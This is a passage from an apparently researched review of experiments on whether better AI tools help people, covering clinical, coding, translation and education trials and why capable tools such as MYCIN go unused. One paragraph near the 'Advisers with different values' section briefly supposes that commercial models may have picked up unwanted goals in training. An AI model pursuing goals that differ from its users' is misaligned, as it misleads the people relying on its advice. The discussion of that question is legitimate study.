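Jiao and colleagues caution that a successful handoff doesn't prove the junior understood the senior's reasoning. The junior might have worked out part of the answer on its own, or the senior might have corrected its mistakes. Both papers used language models as the weaker partners, so neither shows that people would find the reasoning easier to follow.

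A partner can also cause trouble without being less skilled. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares AI agents with people on six team tasks. On three of them, every model succeeded in every run. In another task, teammates must pool clues to work out who caused a car crash. When one teammate went quiet, the models named the right driver in only 20% of runs.

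## Do people do better when the AI assisting them improves?

In many experiments on teamwork, a simulated person or a weaker program replaces the human partner. Other researchers have tested real people with and without AI help. A few have also given similar people stronger or weaker AI systems, which is the most direct way to find out whether a more capable helper helps more.

### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

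*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so most of the experiments tested an earlier generation of AI.

The experiments used different scores, such as accuracy, error and quality. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to an effect size called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. Hedges' g also includes a small correction for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

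On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a gain of 6.4 points, enough to move an average person above about 74% of those working alone. But people with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations, or 2.3 points. The experiments therefore showed augmentation on average but not complementarity, in which people with AI outperform both people alone and AI alone.

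The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of two tasks tested with the same experimental design and equally accurate AI.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Across all the experiments, people working with AI did better than either people or the AI alone, by 0.46, when people were stronger at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. The reason may be that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

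Help is the gain over what a person would have achieved alone. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points on the hotel reviews and by 9 on the birds. Across the experiments, the gain over people alone was 0.74 when the AI was stronger and about 0.46 when people were. People gained more from AI systems that outperformed them, even though they would have done better still by accepting every answer. But this compares different tasks and different people, so it doesn't show what happens when a given person's AI improves.

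The kind of task mattered too. The person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 when choosing from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image. That gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments divided the task between them in advance.

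Researchers have put much effort into showing users the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer. On average, neither made a significant difference.

### Improving on a better AI

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) looks at individual cases instead of averages. It sorts them by whether the person's own judgment, the AI's answer and the final decision were right. If the final decision always follows the person and the AI when they agree, only their disagreements matter. Complementarity then requires each to improve on the other, which means that the person corrects more of the AI's mistakes than she introduces, and the AI corrects more of her mistakes than it introduces.

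Suppose a doctor is right about 70% of patients, her mistakes are independent of the AI's, and she chooses the right answer 75% of the time when they disagree. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients as the AI improves.

| Patients | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 665 |
| Only the AI right | 240 | 285 |
| Only the doctor right | 140 | 35 |
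| Both wrong | 60 | 15 |
| **Final decision right** | **845** | **905** |

With the weaker AI, which is right about 800 patients on its own, the doctor gets 845 right. With the stronger one, which is right about 950, she gets 905 right, because it leaves her few mistakes to correct and she sometimes overrules it when it is right. To improve on the stronger AI's decisions, she would have to pick the right side in more than 89% of their disagreements, compared with 63% for the weaker AI. Alone she would be right about 700 patients, so the weaker AI helps her get 145 more right and the stronger one 205 more. A better AI can therefore help a person more even when complementarity disappears, meaning that the two together no longer do better than the AI alone.

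This assumes that she remains equally good at settling disagreements. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", in which people gradually become less willing to correct an AI that is much better than they are. But the studies also include evidence of successful teams. People and AI together can still outperform either alone, even when people trust the AI too much, as long as the two tend to make mistakes on different cases.

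### Similar workers with thirteen models

The economist Ali Merali has run two experiments that vary the AI but keep the type of user and the tasks the same. Both randomly assigned each worker to use one of 13 language models or no AI. The models differed in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, which is a rough guide to capability.

In the first, described by Merali (2024) in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, 300 professional translators worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each tenfold increase in the model's training compute cut the time per text by 12.3% and raised the grade by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. Translators who had been slow on a test without AI saved 21.1% of their time for each tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for the faster ones.

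In the second experiment, from Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as revising a report or analysing a test comparing two designs. Expert graders scored the work, and a grade of 5 or more out of 7 doubled the worker's pay. On analytical tasks that needed no outside tools, Merali also had the models answer alone.

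| Grade on analytical tasks | With the weakest models | With the strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | about 3.3–3.7 | about 5.0–6.0 |
| Worker with model | about 4.3 | about 4.3 |
| Worker alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Workers improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' answers worse. Many could have earned the bonus by handing in what the model wrote. In the doctor's example, a better AI led to better decisions even though she spoiled some of its answers, but these workers spoiled so much that the entire gain from better models disappeared. Merali suggests that people can improve only on work slightly better than their own, and that they stop once the result reaches a fixed standard.

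The stronger models still saved these workers time, while the quality of their work stayed the same. Workers took 8% less time per task for each year later their model was released, or about two minutes less on a 25-minute task. Merali attributes a little over half of this reduction to training compute and the rest to better methods, but the effect of compute by itself was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

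It is not clear why quality rose for translators and not for the others. One possible explanation, which Merali did not test, is that translators can compare each sentence with the original, while consultants may not easily see that a report is better than the one they would have written. The second experiment also restricted workers to a text chat with little access to tools. On tasks that required several steps in other software, newer models did not clearly reduce the time workers took.

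### Members of the public with medical chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial with the largest gap between an AI's ability and its users' results. Its 1,298 participants, all in the UK, read about medical situations drawn from a set of ten, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

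Models given the full scenario named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average, while people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The models alone chose the correct course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

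The conversations show where the information was lost. The next table gives the share of cases in which each model mentioned a relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In nearly a third of cases, the participant never received a relevant suggestion. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important symptoms. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care while the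 other was told to lie down in a dark room.

An even larger loss came afterwards, when participants left out relevant conditions that the model had mentioned. In about half of the cases where the model had mentioned at least one, the participant's final answer included none. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were right, which is little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

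Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask questions. Bean and colleagues argue that medical chatbots will need to do the same. Giving a chatbot more medical knowledge would do little for someone who leaves out the decisive symptom or can't tell which of three suggestions to believe.

They also checked whether tests without real people could have predicted the failure. Scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions did not predict it, and neither did simulations in which another language model played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but how well they did on a scenario had no relationship with how well real people did on it. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments on AI teammates in which the human is simulated.

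The participants acted out a written scenario and were not ill themselves. They used models from 2024, and a model that asks better questions might do much better. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

Doctors have had similar trouble. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which AI did not improve radiologists' reading of chest X-rays, and another in which a language model only slightly improved physicians' diagnoses. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

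### Software developers

The longest series of measurements comes from programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

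Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. They were free to ignore the AI when they thought it would not help, so a developer who judged this well should have lost little or no time. Their mistaken estimates suggest that they could not tell when the AI was slowing them down.

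This was a hard setting for AI because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, had strict quality standards, and were already familiar to the developers. Becker and colleagues say the result does not mean that AI is useless elsewhere or that later systems would fail in the same setting.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can carry out a programming task by themselves.

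| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| New trial, 10 of the original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates moved from a slowdown to a speed-up, but neither new result is statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI, and these were likely the tasks where AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this selection effect worse. The returning developers may have improved through practice as well as better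 tools.

Surveys avoid the problem of finding people willing to work without AI, but they depend on people's own estimates. In a METR survey published in May 2026, 349 technical workers reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2. METR doubts the effect is that large, and the developers in its first trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

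Another way round the problem is to compare a stronger model with a weaker one, so that nobody has to go without AI. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the stronger Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This is good evidence that a better model can help people more, at least on a task like this one. A user can tell at once from a program's running time whether a change was an improvement, while Merali's consultants had no such measure of their reports.

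Evidence from ordinary work is less encouraging. In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and developers who had been using it went back to an older model, mostly Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written trade article, reports that Yining Hua of Harvard used this as a natural experiment and found that developers got work merged, or accepted into a project, at almost the same rate as before. Five model upgrades during 2026 also brought no reliable increase, although starting to use a coding agent had a much larger effect.

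The two findings can both be right. METR's participants worked alone on one program, but in most companies another person has to review code before it is used. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity more than they raised output. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and asked for revisions more often. Faster coding helps a firm little if the code then waits for review. The comparisons also used different models, and Opus 4.8 may be closer to Fable 5 than Opus 4.6 is.

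Bottlenecks of this kind do not always cancel the gains. In an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how METR analysed the data. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

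### The form of the advice

How an AI presents its advice can matter more than how often the advice is right. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that recommends doses of fluid and blood-pressure-raising drugs for patients with sepsis in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. By a standard estimate from past records, its recommendations were better overall than what doctors had done, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, where doctors most want help.

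The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex cases each. The AI's advice took one of three forms, and each physician also decided one case without AI advice. An expert panel had already rated every possible treatment.

| Form of advice | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed it | Optimal decisions they actually made |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 31.8% | 56.3% |
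| Two or three treatments to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| One to three treatments to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% |

Of the three forms of advice, the list of treatments to avoid was the highest in quality, but physicians did worst with it and best with the single recommendation, a statistically significant difference. No form of advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than working unaided, so the experiment doesn't establish that the AI helped. It does show that physicians can do much better than the advice they receive. The chatbot users in the medical trial did much worse than the advice they received, though it was far more accurate and their task was easier.

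Physicians with a single recommendation seem to have used it as a starting point. When it was poor, they often chose a neighbouring treatment, with slightly more or less fluid or drugs, and these choices were much more likely to be optimal than those further away. A few wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me". Physicians who saw several options were more likely to pick one of them whether or not it was good, and some found conflicting options frustrating. The researchers had expected the less prescriptive forms of advice to protect physicians from bad advice.

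In another experiment, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people solve a puzzle from the board game Connect Four or Othello with an AI coach, then solve similar puzzles alone. The researchers held the coach's knowledge constant by always giving it the best next move. The coach would explain the position or just give the move, depending on what the player asked for.

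Players who thought aloud during the coached puzzle tended to do better later without the coach (a correlation of +0.36), and those who asked directly for the answer tended to do worse (−0.22). Players also tended to do better later when the coach gave explanations, and worse when it gave ready-made moves. These are correlations, and players who think aloud may simply be more interested or more able. But the coach always had the best move available, so differences in its knowledge cannot explain why some players learned more than others.

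This experiment, unlike the others, measures help by what people can do afterwards without the AI. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study of students in which free access to a language model improved their results during practice but worsened them once the model was taken away. A version designed to make students do more of the thinking avoided much of this harm. A more capable model could improve practice results further without reducing the later harm, since it gives people less reason to work things out for themselves.

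### Advisers with different values

None of the individual trials described above deliberately gave the AI a goal that conflicted with the user's. The medical chatbots and their users were working toward the same diagnosis but failed to pass information to each other. Merali's workers failed to recognise work that was better than their own, METR's developers misjudged when a tool would save them time, and the sepsis AI was inaccurate in hard cases. Commercial models may have picked up unwanted goals in training, but these trials were not designed to detect them. The trials are therefore evidence about unequal knowledge and poor communication, and don't show whether people would benefit from a more capable AI with a different goal, like the adviser who earns a commission.

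Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed each person eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. In one dilemma, a parent must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. For someone who puts family first, one adviser recommended family time because being present is a way of caring. A second also recommended family time, but because saying no now would leave the parent free for a bigger offer later. The third also appealed to care for the family, but recommended the promotion because the money would support the children.

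When participants chose whom to ask for advice, they most often picked the adviser that matched their values but not the decision those values favoured (40% of choices). This was about 8 percentage points ahead of the adviser that matched both, and 10 ahead of the one that matched only the decision. People may look for an adviser who shares their values but sees another side of the question.

The preference weakened when participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks. Choices shifted towards the adviser that matched them in both respects, and participants became less willing to use any adviser. They chose no adviser 12% of the time when the task was to give advice, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf. In economic models of advice, someone whose adviser has moderately different goals often does better by handing over the decision than by asking for a recommendation.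 These participants were more reluctant to hand over the decision than to take advice, even with an adviser built to match their values.

Park and colleagues measured which advisers people chose, but not whether the advice left them better off. They measured participants' values with 21 questionnaire items, which may not predict what someone would decide in a given dilemma. The three advisers differed in their values and recommendations but not in ability, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would accept a greater difference in values from a more capable adviser.

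## Why do capable tools go unused by the people they were meant for?

Most participants in these experiments used an AI because researchers had given them one. Outside an experiment, people can ignore a tool, give it up after a month, or use it for years without gaining what its makers promised. Not using a tool and using it without benefit can produce the same disappointing results, but they need different remedies, because persuading people to use a tool more will help them only if using it does them some good.

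Several explanations usually compete when a capable tool goes unused. The table gives an observation that would support each one.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Weak capability | The tool does badly on the users' own tasks even when an expert operates it |
| Unlike goals | Users can operate the tool but want something else from it than its designers or buyers do |
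| Missing infrastructure | Use rises when people get electricity, a connection or a faster computer |
| Lack of training | Trained people keep using the tool and similar untrained people don't |
| Cost | Use rises when the tool takes less money or time |
| Stigma | People use the tool in private but not in public, or accept a less visible version that works no better |

These causes can combine. If doctors will use a program only when it is fast and they have had some training, providing either speed or training alone will seem to achieve nothing. Researchers would have to test the two changes separately and together to find this out.

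### A program that chose antibiotics

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that helped doctors choose antibiotics before a laboratory had identified the microbe causing an infection. It asked the doctor about the patient, applied if-then rules based on specialists' judgement, and recommended drugs and doses. It could also explain its reasoning. Doctors needed such help. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of the team's book about the project, reports considerable evidence that doctors often chose antibiotics badly.

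In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the computer program MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program.

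| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases where treatment missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Five specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 0 or 1 each |
| Fellow in infectious diseases | 60% | 1 |
| Patients' own doctors | 57.5% | 0 |
| Resident (doctor in training) | 45% | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the test is good evidence that it performed at about a specialist's level, but not that it was better. Nobody came close to 100%, partly because the raters disagreed. In one case, four of them chose penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, and the other four called that choice unacceptable. The patients' own doctors never missed a treatable microbe either, but they relied on giving several drugs at once. In six of the ten cases, they prescribed two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

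Yet MYCIN never entered routine use. Doctors had no chance to reject it, because its builders stopped developing it in 1978 without running the tests they had planned on hospital wards. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the book, the builders explain that they expected doctors to find it unacceptable "for mundane reasons".

To use MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. MYCIN ran on a shared research computer that was often slow, so a consultation could have taken half an hour or more. Most doctors also seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, and MYCIN's builders doubted they would go to so much trouble for a second opinion. "Good Advice is Not Enough", an editorial by the builders, discusses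 this lesson.

Time and infrastructure are the best-supported explanations for why MYCIN went unused, but its builders' goals also played a part. They wanted to advance AI research as well as medicine, and the two aims competed for the same resources. By 1978 they had found weaknesses in MYCIN's design that they preferred to work on in a new setting. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving Stanford, and money to extend the program to other infections was hard to find. Weak capability explains little of the original decision, though it would have become a problem later, because new antibiotics arrived over the next five years and nobody updated MYCIN's rules.

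All this depends on the builders' prediction of what doctors would do. A version of MYCIN that read the laboratory results by itself and answered within minutes would have tested that prediction. If doctors had still ignored the program, the more likely obstacle would have been that they were satisfied with their own choices.

### Devices that people give up

Many people stop using their wheelchairs, hearing aids and other assistive devices. In a survey published in 1993, Phillips and Zhao found that 227 adults with various disabilities had completely abandoned 29.3% of their devices. They gave up mobility aids more often than other kinds, and most often abandoned devices in the first year or after five years of use.

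People were more likely to abandon an assistive device if nobody had considered their opinion when choosing it, if it had been easy to obtain, if it performed poorly, or if their needs had changed. Of the four, changed needs had the strongest association with abandonment, as Petrie, Carmien and Lewis (2018) note in *Assistive Technology Abandonment*.

People's needs can change, so a device that suited them at first may not suit them later, especially if its settings are hard to adjust. Petrie and colleagues give the examples of someone whose sight is steadily getting worse, someone whose tremor grows until a doctor adjusts the medication, and someone with dyslexia who spells worse when tired. They cite earlier researchers who blame the myth that a person's needs have to be assessed only once.

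Newer figures don't show whether the rate has changed. *The use of evidence-based guidance to enable reliable and accurate measurements*, which concerns equipment for older people's homes, puts the commonly reported rate at about 30% one year after delivery. A 2026 review of devices for people with low vision, *From abandonment to adoption*, calls the basic research limited and outdated. It cites a 2018 finding that people had abandoned only 17% of magnifiers, filters and similar aids from one clinic, but after just three months. The review also describes a rate of up to 78% for hearing aids as contemporary, but Petrie and colleagues give the same figure and cite sources from 1996 and 1999.

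People sometimes stop using a tool for good reasons. A person who has recovered may no longer need a walker, and many blind people have replaced dedicated colour detectors with phone apps that do the same job. But recovery is seldom the only reason. Ro, An and colleagues (2026) interviewed stroke survivors living at home for *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke*. The devices they no longer used were mostly standing frames, walkers and wheelchairs from hospital rehabilitation. Some people had stopped because they could move better, but for most of these devices they also mentioned cost, bulk or a replacement. Others had given up ankle braces that no longer fitted because the limb kept changing.

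An abandonment rate therefore mixes failures with successes. To separate them, researchers would have to ask whether the person still has difficulty with the task the device was for. They would also have to ask soon after the person stops using the device, because someone who gave up a wheelchair years ago may misremember why. Petrie and colleagues built a phone app that prompts people seven times a day to report what they are doing, whether they are using their device and whether it is causing problems.

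Several of the rival explanations have some support. Phillips and Zhao found that poor performance predicted abandonment, so some of these devices were not very capable. Neglect of users' opinions also predicted it, which suggests that professionals sometimes chose devices for purposes the users didn't share, or misjudged what they needed. Devices that were easy to obtain were more likely to be abandoned, which seems to count against cost as the main cause. But people who struggle to obtain a device may be those who need it most, and would keep it for that reason.

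Stigma is harder to measure. *Usability, occupational performance and satisfaction evaluation of a smart environment* cites a study by Verza and colleagues in which the patient not accepting the device made up 30.3% of the reasons for non-use. Some people see a device as confirmation that they are disabled and have lost their independence. But non-acceptance is a broad category, and stigma is only one of the reasons people give up hearing aids. *Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices and Other Technologies* also lists malfunctions, appearance, the degree of hearing loss and poor funding. Offering people two hearing aids with the same sound quality, one of them much less visible, would show how much appearance and stigma matter. The switch to phone apps for detecting colours can't show this, because a phone is less conspicuous but also does many other things.

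### Laptops in Peruvian schools

One Laptop per Child, a programme that began at the MIT Media Lab, set out to give cheap, sturdy laptops to children in poor regions. Its founders advertised them at $100 each, but governments eventually paid about $200. Peru bought about 902,000, more than any other country. Its rural schools clearly needed help, since even in 2016 only 17% of their second-grade pupils met the national standard in mathematics, compared with 37% in towns.

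The laptops came with 39 applications and about 200 e-books, but no internet access. Teachers were supposed to get 40 hours of training.

In *Laptops in the Long-Run*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2024) followed 531 rural primary schools in Peru. In 2009, 296 of them, chosen at random, joined the One Laptop per Child programme, and by the end of that year they had about one laptop per pupil. The other 235 schools had almost no laptops until 2011 and reached 0.4 per pupil by 2019. The table combines results from this paper with updated figures from the researchers' summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026).

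| Outcome | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|
| Second-grade mathematics and reading | None detected |
| Pupils moving up a grade each year | −1.0 percentage point |
| Finishing primary school on time | −2.1 percentage points, possibly due to chance |
| Finishing primary or secondary school at all, or enrolling at university | None detected |
| Skill with the programme's laptops | +0.4 standard deviations |
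| Skill with ordinary computers | +0.17 standard deviations, borderline |
| Skill with the internet | None detected |
| Reasoning, vocabulary, working memory | No clear effect |

The study found no statistically significant effect on learning, and it was large enough to rule out average gains on second-grade tests above 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.03 in reading. The evidence of harm is weaker. The 2024 paper reported statistically significant delays in finishing school, but they were no longer significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The abstract of the 2025 version, *Laptops in the Long Run*, reports only "some evidence" that fewer pupils moved up a grade.

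In a 2013 survey of 140 of the schools, teachers in the programme reported using computers in class for only 0.8 hours a week more than the 3.7 hours reported in other schools, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of pupils who had used one of the laptops at home the day before was 20 percentage points higher in programme schools. Low use in lessons was one problem. Another was that children who did use the laptops became good at operating them without improving at mathematics or reading.

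Cost was not an obstacle, because families didn't have to pay for the laptops, and stigma is unlikely where every child in the school has one. Electricity was not the main obstacle either, because the government chose schools that had it or gave them solar panels. The lack of internet access may have mattered more. Cueto and colleagues cite a study of Peruvian schools by Lakdawala and others, which found that test scores were 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations higher one year after a school got internet access and 0.06 to 0.11 higher after five years. That study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have contributed to the rise.

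Training was a problem, but more of the same training would probably not have solved it. In the survey, 28% of teachers in the comparison schools said they had received training on the laptops, and the programme raised that share by 35 percentage points. Even so, teachers in the programme were no better at using the laptops, other computers or the internet. Nobody tested whether closer support with planning lessons would have worked better.

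Some of the evidence also fits the idea that the government and the pupils had different goals. The government wanted better school results, but the programme's clearest effect on how pupils used the laptops was a 14-point rise in the share using them for entertainment. The laptops may have served the pupils' own goals, though the study did not measure how much pupils enjoyed them.

The most important question is whether the laptop was a capable tool at all. It could run software and display books, but a pupil who was behind in mathematics needed teaching. Cueto and colleagues note that where technology has raised results in developing countries, the gains have often come from structured schemes, such as after-school programmes with extra teaching time. A trial could compare laptops alone, laptops with lessons designed around them, and the same extra lessons without laptops. If the last two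 groups did equally well, any gains would be due to the lessons.

The comparison schools also had some laptops, so the trial compared many laptops with few. By 2013, the comparison schools were about as likely as the programme's schools to have at least one laptop, but the researchers found the same results in the earlier years, when the gap was wider. VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), an article about the study, adds that only about a fifth of pupils took their laptops home, although in principle all could.

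### The same advice in a better form

If poor fit keeps people from using a good tool, redesigning it around their needs should increase its use even if it becomes no more capable. MYCIN's builders tried this with a successor, ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy. Cancer doctors at Stanford already filled in a paper form at each visit, so the team put the same form on a screen. Doctors needed half an hour of training and then five to seven minutes per patient, and the program printed their notes for them. ONCOCIN went into limited use in May 1981, a stage MYCIN never reached. But it did a different job for different doctors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

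*Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* (Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in 28 American clinics. An alert appeared when a doctor opened the record of a patient who had a certain type of heart failure and was not taking a recommended beta-blocker, a drug that prolongs such patients' lives. Half the clinics got a standard alert from the company that supplied their record system, and the others got one that the researchers had designed with doctors and patients. Both alerts recommended a beta-blocker, but the researchers' alert also showed the patient's recent blood pressure and heart rate, and let the doctor order a usual starting dose without leaving the screen.

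Doctors prescribed a beta-blocker after 15 of the 106 redesigned alerts (14%) and after none of the 59 standard ones. They also engaged with 62% of the redesigned alerts and 29% of the standard ones. That second comparison is less convincing, because "engaging" meant doing anything except dismissing the alert outright, and the redesigned alert had no dismiss button. The easiest way to close it was to accept the order, and two doctors ordered the drug by accident. (Trinkley and colleagues left these two orders out of the 15.)

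This trial is the best direct evidence here that redesign alone can raise uptake, but it was small. Only 83 patients triggered an alert, and the researchers stopped early because the standard version had changed nothing. The two alerts also used different rules to select patients. The statistical test treated every alert as independent, though some involved the same doctor or patient.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, is a larger example. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. In 2024 Penda gave them an AI tool that commented on a case when they pressed a button. The advice was good, with 85 of 100 audited comments rated 4 or 5 out of 5 and none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice, much as members of the public did with medical chatbots.

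Penda then rebuilt the tool to check each stage of a visit automatically. It shows a green tick if all is well, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Penda randomly gave the new version to half of its clinicians and ran it invisibly for the rest. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, so showing clinicians the warnings made almost no difference.

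Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the advice often came too late, so they cut the average response time to under three seconds. They also coached clinicians, asked respected colleagues to promote the tool, and told each clinician how she ranked against her peers. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at about 40% among those without it. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the first month, they found 4.3% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. In the following period, they found 12.7% fewer.

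The tool used the same language model, GPT-4o, throughout. Penda had decided against slower reasoning models, judging that clinicians would gain more from a quick answer than from a more sophisticated one. But Penda also adjusted the model's instructions to reduce needless warnings, which arguably made the tool better. And because it made all these changes at about the same time, we can't tell how much speed, coaching or social pressure each contributed. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and helped analyse it.

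Greater use has not yet led to a measurable benefit for patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomised trial of the tool with 9,347 patients. Clinicians who had the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but not by enough to rule out chance.

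Part of the reason may be that clinicians still used the advice too little. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the warnings fully and 57% partly, and the experts considered the clinicians' decisions on whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. The tool also had little room to improve this outcome, since treatment succeeded for 98% of patients whose clinicians did not have it.

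## Does progress made for one group's needs reach groups with other needs?

Penda could rebuild its tool around its own clinicians, but most people use technology that companies developed for other customers. They are more likely to benefit when it improves if their circumstances are similar to those of the customers who paid for it.

Economists have studied this question mainly to explain why some countries remain much less productive than others. On one view, the most valuable knowledge applies almost everywhere and travels easily, so discoveries made in rich countries spread and close the gap. Governments elsewhere mainly need to remove obstacles to adopting them. The *inappropriate-technology hypothesis* holds that companies direct research at the conditions of those who pay for it, so a breakthrough may be worth little under other conditions, even to people who can get it freely. In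 Harvard's *Who Benefits from Technological Progress*, the economist Jacob Moscona notes that the idea has been prominent since the 1960s, but economists know little about how much it matters in practice.

The hypothesis concerns groups with different needs. A company that breeds maize for Iowa hasn't worked on the pests that farmers in Kenya face, though it may have nothing against those farmers.

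### Two insects that eat maize

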